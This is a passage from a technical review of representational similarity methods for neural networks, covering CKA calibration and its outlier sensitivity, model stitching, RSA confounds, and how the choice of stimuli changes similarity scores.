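Gröger and colleagues then re-examined the evidence for Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared the activations of 12 language models with those of 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all, on 1,024 images and the accompanying texts. The ratio of a model's units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. For each pair they took the highest score across layers, as Huh and colleagues did.

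Gröger and colleagues tested whether vision models agree more with language models that are more capable. They correlated the scores with a ranking of the language models by performance, before and after calibration. Their similarity measures included Procrustes similarity, which uses the same best-fitting rotation as the shape metric of Williams and colleagues.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, before | After |
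|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, 10 neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, 100 neighbors | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from only 48 of the pairs because the method requires a lot of computation. Mutual kNN hardly changed, as expected, because its baseline with 10 neighbors is only about 0.01 for every pair of layers, regardless of width. A smaller test with video models gave similar results. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with model size, while mutual kNN was higher for the larger models.

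Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Researchers disagree about what this local agreement means.

The CKA correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86, but it is not zero. The increase in similarity with capability largely disappeared, but the vision and language models still shared some large-scale structure. All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance at the 5% level, by both global and local measures.

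It is also unclear how much of the original trend was due to width. Debiased CKA has a baseline of zero at any layer width, but its correlation with capability was still 0.65 before calibration.

*From Plato to Aristotle* argues that calibrating the maximum could itself have removed the trend in ordinary CKA. Each shuffle recomputes the maximum over all layer pairs, so the threshold should lie near the highest baseline among them, even if the real match is at a different pair. Suppose two models have a CKA of 0.40 at a pair of layers with a chance baseline of 0.10, and another pair has a baseline of 0.38. Calibrating the first pair alone gives 0.33, but calibrating the maximum gives only 0.03. If larger models have layers of higher effective dimension, calibrating the maximum lowers their scores more and could hide a real increase in agreement.

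This seems a serious objection to the linear CKA result, but it does not obviously explain the debiased one. Debiased CKA has a baseline of zero everywhere, so it should avoid the problem, and by the paper's own argument calibration should preserve the order of scores that clearly differ. Yet the correlation for debiased CKA fell to −0.01. Perhaps the debiased scores differed by no more than chance variation. Reporting calibrated scores for individual layer pairs next to the calibrated maximum would help to separate these explanations.

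Gröger and colleagues report whether calibrated evidence for convergence is present, but they do not claim to prove or disprove convergence, because similarity has no ground-truth scale. They also note that their statistical guarantee assumes the inputs are interchangeable. If a stimulus set contains ten photographs of each object, shuffling the photographs freely breaks up these groups, and the threshold may be wrong. Researchers then need to restrict the shuffling, for example by moving whole groups.

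### What remains after calibration

A high CKA score mostly reflects agreement along the directions of largest variance. Calibration and debiasing set the zero point of the scale but do not change this. Klabunde and colleagues describe tests in which researchers removed principal components from a network's representation, and CKA between the original and the reduced version stayed high even after accuracy had dropped by more than 15%.

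A handful of inputs can also create such a direction. Two layers of 1,000 units might respond in unrelated ways to 990 of 1,000 photographs, while for the other ten, each layer adds one fixed pattern of activity about ten times as strong as an ordinary response. CKA between the layers is then above 0.99, even if the two patterns don't resemble each other, and it stays there after debiasing or calibration. The agreement counts as real under shuffling because both layers do respond distinctively to the same ten photographs, but the score is a poor guide to how the layers respond to the other 990.

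*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that very wide and very deep image networks contain long runs of consecutive layers with almost identical representations according to CKA. These runs showed up as bright blocks in tables of layer-by-layer scores. Removing the first principal component, the direction of largest variance, greatly shrank the blocks.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced that component to a small group of images. In one network these images had blue backgrounds, and in another with the same design but a different random start they had white ones. Their values along the first component were orders of magnitude larger than the median. Leaving the most extreme 10% of images out of the comparison removed the blocks in all three training runs of a 164-layer network,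 and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. The blocks had appeared even though the study used a debiased form of CKA.

Two networks can have low CKA because each reacts strongly to its own set of images. This appears to be why layers inside the blocks had very low CKA with the corresponding layers of a network from another random start. We may learn little from such a low score about how the two networks represent the other images.

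Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) analyzed this sensitivity mathematically in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They copy a representation and move some of the points in the copy a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches a limit that is usually small. If only one point is moved, the limit is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of points, so in a large dataset one extreme outlier can bring the score close to zero.

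They also showed that such a move need not affect what a network can do. In the last hidden layer of an image classifier, they shifted part of the data in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA with the original fell to about 0, but the same linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy.

In another experiment they retrained the classifier to keep its outputs but change the CKA scores between its layers. Its original accuracy was 85.9%. Making all the layers look similar reduced this to 85.5%, and making them all look different reduced it to 85.4%. They also made the table of scores resemble a Christmas tree, with an accuracy of 85.5%. In the network whose layers all looked similar, they found that training had pushed a group of images from one class far from the rest, much as in the theorem.

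These manipulations were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit CKA or the work based on it. They note that the problematic changes may never arise in many applications. The findings of Nguyen and colleagues are more worrying because the dominant images appeared during ordinary training.

Shared inputs can also produce high scores. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network. Davari and colleagues found that the early layers of a trained network had fairly high CKA with those of an untrained one, even though the two networks' filters looked completely different. Shuffling cannot remove this effect. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using regression to subtract the part of each network's similarities that similarities among the raw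 inputs can explain.

None of this work produced an agreed replacement for CKA, and no measure was consistently the best in the comparisons that Klabunde and colleagues review. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and saying what kind of similarity each one captures. Another simple check is to recompute CKA without the inputs that have the largest activations.

### Where CKA works well

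The main argument for CKA is that it produces sensible results when researchers know what to expect. If they train the same network twice from different random starts, the fifth layer of one should resemble the fifth layer of the other more than it resembles the second or the ninth. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA consistently identified corresponding layers, whereas earlier measures did not. It also found correspondences between networks with different architectures.

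*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* repeated the test with five copies of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained from different random starts. For every layer, the best match in another copy was the layer at the same position. Both ordinary CKA and the version that subtracts the similarity of the raw inputs gave this result, so the matches did not depend only on the photographs.

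CKA gives more weight to directions of large variance, which probably helps here because those are the directions that retrained networks mostly share. The task also requires only that the correct layer score higher than the others, so a baseline that raises all the scores equally doesn't change the result.

The baseline can still affect the ranking if the candidate layers differ in effective dimension and the stimulus set is small, in which case debiased CKA is safer. A reliable ranking also requires networks without dominant inputs. Inside the blocks that Nguyen and colleagues studied, neighboring layers have nearly the same score, so the best match among them is close to arbitrary, and agreement between training runs breaks down. This happens mainly in networks that are large relative to their training data.

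Davari and colleagues add that researchers should know how the networks were trained, though this is often unknown for models downloaded from the internet. Even when CKA finds the correct layer, the match may be weak, since the best available match can have a score of 0.3.

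## What does it show when one network can use another's activations?

CKA compares the geometry of two representations but doesn't test whether either network could use the other's activations. Model stitching tests this directly. Researchers freeze two networks, cut each at some layer, and train only a small map from the early layers of one (the source) to the later layers of the other (the receiver). The map is usually affine, meaning it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant to each unit. A common score is relative accuracy, the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's. If the receiver alone is right 95% of the time and the stitched network 93%, the relative accuracy is about 0.98.

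Researchers usually keep the map weak by applying the same small matrix at every position in the image. If both layers have 64 features per position, the map has only 4,160 parameters to train.

The reference in this test is the receiver and its task. The score depends only on the information the receiver needs for that task, so two networks that both encode this information can get a perfect score even if they differ in almost everything else they encode.

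### The early evidence for universality

The first stitching studies seemed to show that networks learn interchangeable parts. Lenc and Vedaldi found that some early layers of a network trained to recognize places were compatible with AlexNet, an object classifier. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined networks with the same design but different random starts, and found that a single affine map matched them surprisingly well.

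Bansal and colleagues drew the broadest conclusion. Their results favored an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks end up with roughly similar internals, over a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every training run produces different ones. Stitching networks from different random starts added at most about 3 percentage points of error, whichever layer they cut. Stitching a network trained without labels into one trained with labels added at most about 5. In one such comparison, stitching added at most 3 points, although CKA between the same networks varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers.

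They also found that better networks could improve weaker ones. Early layers trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a receiver trained on 10,000. When the source was an untrained network, used as a control, the penalty was high, especially at later layers. This suggested that the map alone did not produce the accuracy seen with trained sources.

These experiments joined only corresponding layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and stitched every block of each network into every block of the others. Each source layer worked in place of nearly every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, though they had expected it to work well in place of only one or two at a similar depth.

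If stitching accuracy measures similarity, a late layer that has nearly finished sorting images into classes is similar to an early layer that has barely begun. Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. The map may need to pass on only the class of each image, or it may produce unrealistic activations that the receiver still classifies correctly. They compared the map's output with the receiver's normal activations, but the differences were too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

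### Two ways to train the map

The result depends heavily on how researchers train the map. In task-loss matching, they adjust it until the stitched network gives the correct labels. In direct matching, they adjust it until its output resembles the receiver's own activations for the same image. With r for the source's representation, A for the receiver, s for the map and y for the correct label of image x, the two goals are

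$$\text{task loss: } \min_{s}\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Loss}\big(A_{>\ell}(s(r(x))),\,y\big)\qquad \text{direct: } \min_{s}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|s(r(x))-A_{\le\ell}(x)\|$$

Direct matching needs no labels, and for an affine map it is close to ordinary linear regression. Researchers can then report either the remaining distance or the accuracy of the stitched network.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) compared the two methods on ten copies each of ResNet-18 and ViT-Ti, a small vision transformer, all trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They first stitched each network to itself and checked whether each layer scored as most similar to itself. They then checked whether each layer's best match in another copy was the layer at the same position. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

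| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Other copy, ResNet-18 | Other copy, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.11 | 34.81 |

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for ResNet-18s, which have 8 layers each, and 8.3% of the time for ViT-Tis, which have 12. Task-loss matching therefore did little better than guessing when comparing two transformers, though no method did well on that comparison.

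The perfect scores for direct matching within a network are partly expected, because a map that changes nothing reproduces a layer's own activations exactly. But task-loss training started from the direct-matching solution and still moved away from it. Most pairs of layers had almost full relative accuracy, so tiny differences probably decided which layer came first. The failures therefore show that task-loss accuracy ranks layers poorly, not that it rates a layer as unlike itself.

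Balogh and Jelasity think task-loss matching goes wrong because it creates out-of-distribution activations, which are unlike any the receiver normally gets. To test this, they trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal activations from unusual ones, then scored how well it separated the map's output from the receiver's own activations (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For task-loss matching, the score was often close to 1 even when the stitched network was highly accurate. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the activations also tended to be normal.

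This supports the second explanation from Hernandez and colleagues but doesn't quite prove it. The detector shows that the activations are unusual, but not that the high accuracy depends on this. Direct matching is also biased, because it penalizes differences that the receiver's later layers would ignore.

### Why the labels can be enough

The first explanation, that the map needs to pass on only the class, is easy to demonstrate with a ten-class example. Suppose the source's activations form ten tight clusters with centers μ₁ to μ₁₀, and the receiver's average activations for its own ten classes are ν₁ to ν₁₀. We want an affine map s(z) = Wz + b that sends each center to the corresponding class mean. Subtracting the tenth center from the others leaves nine equations:

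$$W(\mu_c-\mu_{10})=\nu_c-\nu_{10},\qquad c=1,\dots,9$$

A solution exists whenever the nine differences on the left are linearly independent, which is almost certain for randomly placed clusters in a layer with nine or more units. Setting b = ν₁₀ − Wμ₁₀ then sends the tenth center, μ₁₀, to ν₁₀.

The stitching map sends a point near its class mean, μ_c + ε, to ν_c + Wε. If the clusters are tight enough, every input is mapped close to one of the receiver's class means, and the stitched network makes no mistakes as long as the receiver classifies those means correctly.

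An exact map exists whatever the clusters represent and however they are paired with the receiver's classes. For example, if the source's clusters are ten colors and the receiver's classes are ten handwritten digits, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair them, and each pairing has an exact map.

Direct matching can fail in the same way. Suppose every image shows a digit on a colored background, each digit always appears on its own background color, and the source encodes only the color. The best fit to the receiver's activations then maps each color to the mean activation for its digit. If differences between digits account for 60% of the receiver's variance, the fit misses the other 40%, including everything about how each digit was drawn. The remaining distance between the fitted and actual activations would reveal this problem, even though the stitched network may still classify every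 image correctly.

### Stitching colors, birdsong and noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, ran this kind of experiment with trained networks. They put handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset on colored backgrounds. One ResNet-18 learned to name the digit while the color varied at random, and another learned to name the color while the digit varied. They then trained and tested the map on images in which each digit always had the same background color.

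The digit network alone was 97.8% accurate on these images. With a color network as the source, cut before the first block, accuracy rose to 99.9%. A source exposed only to plain patches of color did equally well.

The color network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They showed the source plain color patches and used a receiver trained on gray digits. The receiver was 99.0% accurate on its own task, and the stitched network was 100% accurate on the patches wherever they made the cut.

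Next they replaced the source network with ten random vectors. They made 6,000 noisy copies of each and fed these into the digit network through a trained map. This also worked. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. At later layers the stitched network matched the original's accuracy, as expected from the example with arbitrary pairings.

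They tried more difficult combinations with ResNet-50, a larger network. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Stylized ImageNet replaces the photographs' textures, so that networks have to rely on shape. The birdsong network classifies ten kinds of bird from images of their sound. The last column of the table gives the receiver's accuracy without a source, and all figures are percentages.

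| Source and receiver | Cut before block 1 | Cut before block 3 | Cut before the classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized ImageNet | 58.39 | 61.53 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized ImageNet into ImageNet | 10.61 | 17.60 | 49.17 | 76.13 |
| Ten ImageNet classes into birdsong | 15.40 | 25.00 | 88.40 | 77.98 |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.77 | 96.59 | 100 | 76.13 |

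Some of these comparisons are uneven. Telling ten kinds of photograph apart may be easier than telling ten birdsongs apart, so 88% against 78% doesn't mean that the birdsong network works better with photographs. In the noise and birdsong experiments, the map also learned a task that the receiver had never learned. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the original method, but their first experiment, which didn't, produced the same kind of result.

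They describe the map and the receiver together as "a complex but fixed probe", meaning that the accuracy mainly reflects how well the source separates the classes. When they widened each noise cluster so that the clusters overlapped more, accuracy in one digit network fell from 99.7% to 96.0%.

An untrained source is a useful control only on tasks hard enough for random features to fail. The gray-digit receiver reached 100% accuracy on activations from an untrained network shown color patches, because even random weights keep ten colors apart.

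A gain in accuracy is not good evidence that the source has a better representation, although Bansal and colleagues had proposed that it is. Stitching the color-patch network into the digit network raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and stitching the digit network into the color-patch network raised it from 68.6% to 98.5%. By their reasoning, each representation would be better than the other. Even stitching the digit network into itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, so part of the gain probably came from fitting the map to the test conditions.

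### Images that the source treats as the same

One response is to test what each network ignores. A network that relies only on color should respond the same way to a red 3 and a red 8, while a network that relies on shape should not. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) use such differences to train the map.

For each training photograph x, they start with random noise and adjust the pixels to produce an image x′ that gives almost the same activations in the source as x does. They train the map on x′, with the receiver's response to x′ as the target, and then test the stitched network on ordinary photographs. If the receiver also responds similarly to x and x′, the map learns roughly what it would have learned from x. If the receiver responds differently to them, the map learns the wrong targets and the stitched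 network performs badly on photographs.

The map's training target has to come from the receiver. If researchers trained the map on the correct labels instead, x and x′ would have the same label and the test would not detect the difference.

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four source networks into one receiver, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10: the receiver itself, a copy trained from another random start, a network that learned features without labels, and a network that relied on an added pixel whose color revealed the class. They measured how closely the stitched network's class probabilities agreed with the receiver's on each image.

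Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four sources, even with direct matching. With the new method, agreement quickly fell to chance for the pixel network and fell less for the other three, in the expected order. The method also greatly reduced the map's use of pixel cues that neither network had encountered in training.

Earlier work with ordinary stitching had suggested that standard networks are compatible with robust networks, which researchers train to resist small input changes designed to cause errors. The new method showed differences between the two kinds, and the robust networks were most similar to each other.

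It is hard to say whether the new score is more accurate, because there is no independent measure of how similar the networks are. Athanasiadis and colleagues judge the score by whether its ranking is plausible, and they tested only image classifiers. The method may also be too strict. The artificial images start as noise and may look nothing like photographs, so two networks could get a low score because they respond differently to images that neither would be given in practice. Still, unlike ordinary stitching, the method correctly rejects the pixel network.

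### Stitching in both directions

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) instead specify what a stitch measures. They define usable information as what a given family of predictors can extract from a representation. If the loss is cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities, the stitching penalty is the label information that the receiver can use in its own representation but cannot get from the source through the permitted maps. Negative penalties count as zero.

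A penalty of zero means that the source supplies everything the receiver needs, but there could still be a penalty in the other direction.

A layer computes its output from its input, so the input always determines the output. If the layer discards information, no map can recover the input from the output. With unrestricted maps, an early layer could therefore always replace a later one. Hernandez and colleagues found the reverse with simple maps, because a simple map cannot compute what the missing layers compute but can easily pass on class information. The direction in which stitching fails therefore depends on the permitted maps as well as on the networks.

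Almudévar and Ortega compared 58 image networks of 14 designs, which gave 12,459 pairs of layers, and trained maps in both directions. The two directions often gave similar results, but for many pairs the results differed widely. Almudévar and Ortega recommend reporting the lower of the two relative accuracies. In the ImageNet experiments above, with the cut before the classifier, relative accuracy was 1.24 from ImageNet to Stylized ImageNet and 0.65 in the other direction, so reporting only the first would have hidden the failure in the second. The two tests did, however, use different images.

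Testing both directions does not solve the problem of color and shape, because those networks stitched successfully both ways. On the usable-information account they should, since each network provides enough information to name the class. The remedy is to test on a more detailed task. Almudévar and Ortega prove that, under certain conditions, two representations that are interchangeable for a detailed task are also interchangeable for any coarser task derived from it.

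In a test on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups, the same representations almost always gave relative accuracy at least as high for the 20 groups as for the 100 classes. Reconstructing the input itself is the most demanding task. A high score on a ten-class task is therefore weak evidence of a shared representation, even if the score is high in both directions.

### What to conclude from a failure or a success

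A stitch may fail only because the training went badly. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, joined large vision models that differ in their training data and methods. In one experiment, they connected the first 2 of 24 layers of DINOv2, trained on images alone, to the later layers of SigLIP2, trained on images and text. When they trained the connecting map only on the labels, the stitched model classified satellite images with 25.1% accuracy. When they first trained the map to reproduce SigLIP2's final features and then on the labels, accuracy was 51.7%.

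The networks, the cut and the kind of map were the same in both cases, so the first result could not have shown that the representations were incompatible. Mai and colleagues suggest that the labels give too weak a signal to train a map beneath many frozen layers. The kind of map also mattered. They used a small two-layer network, and a linear map trained in the same two stages reached only 26.1%.

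Balogh and Jelasity argue that task-loss matching can still provide evidence that two representations are not functionally similar if matching fails. This seems reasonable only if researchers have tried several starting points and training methods. Otherwise, a failure shows only that they did not find a suitable map. Researchers can also train a new classifier directly on the source's activations. If it succeeds, the source contains the information, and the problem is in the map or the receiver.

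When one network succeeds in using another's activations, the trained map between them may account for some of that success, so the test needs a control. Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of map into each network alone and trained it the same way. With a cut at layer 14, DINOv2 scored 59.7% and SigLIP2 scored 62.0%, while joining DINOv2 to SigLIP2 gave 68.0%, so the map alone does not explain the result. The source also had to be good. CLIP, a weaker model, worked well as a receiver, but as a source it did not match the stronger receivers.

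In another test, they cut at layer 22 and trained the map on 1.1 million general images without labels. A simple classifier on the stitched network's features was 53.8% accurate on the satellite images, about the same as one on SigLIP2's own features (53.5%). Matching clusters to labels cannot explain this result, because the map's training included no labels. The result is better evidence of shared structure than a high score after task-loss training, though DINOv2 had already done most of the processing by layer 22 and the map was not linear.

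A successful stitch shows that a map of the permitted kind can turn the source's activations into ones the receiver can use for one task on one set of inputs. It doesn't show that the two networks rely on the same features of the input or process them in the same way. The strength of the evidence for that depends partly on which layers the stitch connects. Near the input, even an untrained source may work, because its activations still contain most of the image. Near the output, a stitch may succeed just because the source separates the classes well. Success in the middle layers is probably the strongest evidence, especially on a task with many classes and with a map trained without labels.

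## How does the choice of stimuli change the verdict?

In the stitching experiments with colored digits, a color classifier could replace a digit classifier because each digit always had its own background color in the test images. CKA, RSA and brain scores also depend on the stimuli, so a different set of images can change the score even when the models stay the same.

### An example with shape and color

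Suppose model A has a single unit that follows how round an object is, and model B has a single unit that follows how red it is. With one unit each, linear CKA reduces to the squared correlation between roundness and redness in the stimuli:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(\text{shape},\text{color})^2}{\mathrm{var}(\text{shape})\,\mathrm{var}(\text{color})}=\rho^2$$

In a stimulus set of tomatoes, cherries, bananas and cucumbers, the round objects are red and the long ones are not, so the correlation ρ between roundness and redness might be 0.9, which gives a CKA of 0.81. Adding limes and red chilies might lower ρ to 0.3 and CKA to 0.09. If every shape appeared equally often in every color, CKA would be zero.

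RSA gives the same figures if the features are normally distributed and the distances are squared Euclidean. Encoding models have the same problem. On the first set of images, model B's predictions would have a correlation of 0.9 with the responses of a neuron that responds only to roundness.

The stimuli also determine how much a shared feature counts toward the score. Suppose both models encode shape in the same way, but model A also encodes color and model B also encodes texture, and the three features are uncorrelated. If shape has s times the variance of each of the other two, CKA is s²/(s² + 1). Images that vary a lot in shape, with s = 3, give a score of 0.9. Images of fifty kinds of apple vary little in shape, so they might have s = 1/3, which gives a score of 0.1.

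The choice of stimuli can even determine whether two equally useful codes look identical. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that respond to directions on a circle, with preferred directions 90° apart. Each neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the neuron's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. Turning all four preferred directions by 45° produces a second code. A linear readout can recover the stimulus perfectly from either code, but no rotation of the activations turns the first into the second, so the distances among stimuli differ between the two codes.

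How much they differ depends on which directions the researchers test. If the first code's preferred directions are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, linear CKA between the two codes is:

| Test directions | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 0.82 |
| 22.5°, 112.5°, 202.5°, 292.5° | 1.00 |
| All directions equally often | 0.94 |

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same kind of effect in networks trained to encode images. They point out that the two codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. If a task gives vertical a special meaning, one code may serve it better, and a difference in the score could then be informative.

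### Different features that produce the same distances

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that large networks, not just one-unit models like the shape and color models, can easily match by accident. RSA compares distances between stimuli, so two systems score well whenever the stimuli that are close on one system's features are also close on the other's. For example, a glossy balloon resembles a light bulb in both shape and surface, and a dog resembles neither. On such images, a system that measures only shape and one that measures only how surfaces reflect light could get a high RSA score.

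They call this a mimic effect. They also describe a modulation effect, in which the score between two fixed systems changes with the stimuli. To show both, they placed birds, dogs, airplanes and bicycles in an imaginary space with two features. One system judged similarity by the straight-line distance between two objects, and the other by the angle between them. The two systems' similarity judgments were highly correlated among birds and bicycles, where distance and angle rose together, but not among dogs and airplanes, where they didn't and the correlation was low.

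In the next simulation, Dujmović and colleagues trained one copy of VGG-16, a common image classifier, on the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained other copies on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position revealed the class. These copies learned to rely on the pixel completely, and their accuracy was near chance without it, while the copy trained on ordinary photographs ignored the pixel.

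For one of the pixel networks, the researchers chose the ten pixel positions to match the distances between classes in the ordinary network, so that classes it represented similarly had pixels close together. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between this network and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to those distances or reversed them. On images without the pixel, the score was low for all the pixel networks.

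In a repeat of the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a network that relied only on a small added patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unmodified images did.

One objection is that the researchers used distances they had already measured to choose positions that would produce this result, and that natural confounds are not arranged so carefully. Their last simulation partly answers this. It used a well-known set of images in six categories, including human and animal faces and bodies, for which other researchers had recorded human brain activity. This time the researchers positioned the pixels using only the hierarchy of categories. They put the pixels for living things near each other and away from those for objects, and put the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies.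 The resulting network matched the human brain data as well as a network trained on natural images did. With random positions, the match was significantly worse.

A hierarchy raises the RSA score so much because it fixes most of the distances between categories. Dogs, cats, airplanes and ships form six pairs, and in almost any system the dog–cat and airplane–ship distances are short and the other four are long. If the two short distances are equal and the four long ones are equal within each system, a system based on texture and one based on outline will have an RSA score of 1 on the category averages.

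These simulations show that a high RSA score on such images cannot establish which features a system uses. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations do not show that ordinary networks match brains because of a confound. The abstract of a later paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that such confounds probably exist in the datasets researchers use. This is plausible, because photographs of animals share colors, textures and backgrounds as well as shapes. Finding the confound behind a particular score is much harder, but the pixel networks suggest a simple test, which is to remove or change a suspected feature in the images and see whether the score falls.

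Two systems' patterns of similarities may match on one set of images and not on the next, so the verdict depends on the stimuli even if a representation is simply a pattern of similarities. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that view, and they would deny that it is a mistake to say two systems share a representation when different features produce the same pattern. Dujmović and colleagues reply that this view hides the differences in mechanism that most neuroscientists want to know about.

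### Similarity that is already in the images

As the work on CKA showed, similar pixels can raise the score between two networks whatever the networks have learned. Cui, Kumar and colleagues, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, correct for this as follows. If K is a network's matrix of similarities among the inputs and K⁰ is the same matrix computed from the pixels, the corrected matrix is

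$$K-\hat\alpha K^{0},\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K,K^{0}\rangle}{\langle K^{0},K^{0}\rangle}$$

The coefficient α̂ comes from an ordinary regression, which makes the remainder as small as possible. The researchers do this for both networks, remove negative eigenvalues from the two remainders, and then compute CKA from them. For RSA they do the same with distances.

In one demonstration on 20 CIFAR-10 images, ordinary CKA between the first layers of two networks with scrambled weights was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between a network trained on ImageNet and the same network after further training on CIFAR-10, although these two should have much more in common. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair scored 0.72. Twenty images is a very small set, and self-similarities may have inflated both original scores.

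In a larger test, Cui and colleagues trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and used the whole CIFAR-10 test set to compare each with a network trained on ImageNet. They checked whether each pair's score was clearly higher than the scores between networks with large random weights. In the third and fourth of eight blocks of layers, none of the 50 trained pairs passed this check with ordinary CKA, but all of them did with corrected CKA. From the fifth block on, almost none passed with either version.

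The advantage depended partly on how the random networks were made. In an earlier version of the same paper, the researchers also made them by shuffling the trained network's weights. With these shuffled networks as the comparison, ordinary CKA identified every trained pair in the third block and 28% in the fourth.

The correction matters most when researchers compare scores from different kinds of input. In the earlier version, Cui and colleagues further trained a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences. They expected the model to change more when the language was easier to tell apart from English. Before the correction, the rank correlation between language similarity and CKA with the original model was −0.36, the opposite of what they expected. After the correction, it was 0.92. With photographs, clip art, sketches and doodles, the correlation rose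 from 0.80 to 0.90. The correction hardly helped to identify networks with similar accuracy on distorted images, raising the average correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

Subtracting input similarity can also remove real agreement. Two networks that copied their inputs would have identical representations, but the correction would leave nothing to compare. If two trained networks both represent brightness because it helps with their tasks, the correction removes some of that shared structure too. The corrected score therefore measures only agreement beyond what the pixels would produce, which is narrower than the overall similarity of the representations. The method also assumes that input similarity adds linearly to the network's own similarities, and Cui and colleagues suggest that this may fail in deeper layers.

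### Sixty-four models on 23 datasets

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) measured how much stimuli matter for the models and images that researchers normally use. It compared 64 vision models: 30 trained to classify labeled images, 20 trained on images without labels (self-supervised models), and 14 trained to match images with text. The 23 datasets included everyday objects, flowers, pets, aircraft, satellite pictures, textures and medical images.

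For each dataset, they calculated linear CKA between every pair of models, which gave 2,016 scores. They then correlated these scores between every pair of datasets. The correlation is high if the pairs of models that are relatively similar on flowers, for example, are also relatively similar on satellite pictures. The mean correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

A ranking from one dataset is a fairly good guide to the ranking on another, but a correlation of 0.756 means that the scores on one dataset account for only about 57% of the variance in the scores on the other. The correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are higher on one dataset than on the other. If three pairs of models score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on another, the correlation is perfect even though every score is 0.3 lower on the second.

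The level of similarity varied between datasets. For example, one group of mainly supervised models had high similarity on pictures of pets and low similarity on ImageNet. Pairs with very high or very low average similarity changed little, while pairs in the middle changed most. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that pairwise similarities rarely transfer between datasets, although their order largely does. A statement such as "these two models have a CKA of 0.6" should therefore include the name of the dataset.

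The kind of training had the largest effect on how consistently model similarities were ranked across stimulus sets. Rankings were most stable for comparisons involving self-supervised models, and least stable for comparisons between supervised and image–text models. Model size had some effect, and architecture had little. The image–text models were the most similar to each other, so high similarity does not guarantee consistency across stimuli.

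The 64 models were not a balanced sample. For example, only image–text models had trained on the largest datasets, so the effects of training objective and data are hard to separate. To check whether this imbalance affected the results, the researchers chose six models, one for each combination of three kinds of training and two architectures, and compared each with the larger groups. Similarities to self-supervised models were again the most consistent. In a separate test of four architectures, versions trained on pictures of places gave more consistent similarities than versions trained on ImageNet, which suggests that the training images matter too.

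Ciernik and colleagues think that labels and captions may tie a model's features to particular categories, so the features transfer poorly to images without those categories. They also mention that self-supervised training tasks are more varied. That variety could make the result partly statistical, because a group of very different models has a wide range of similarity scores, and a wide range tends to produce a higher correlation even if each score shifts just as much between datasets.

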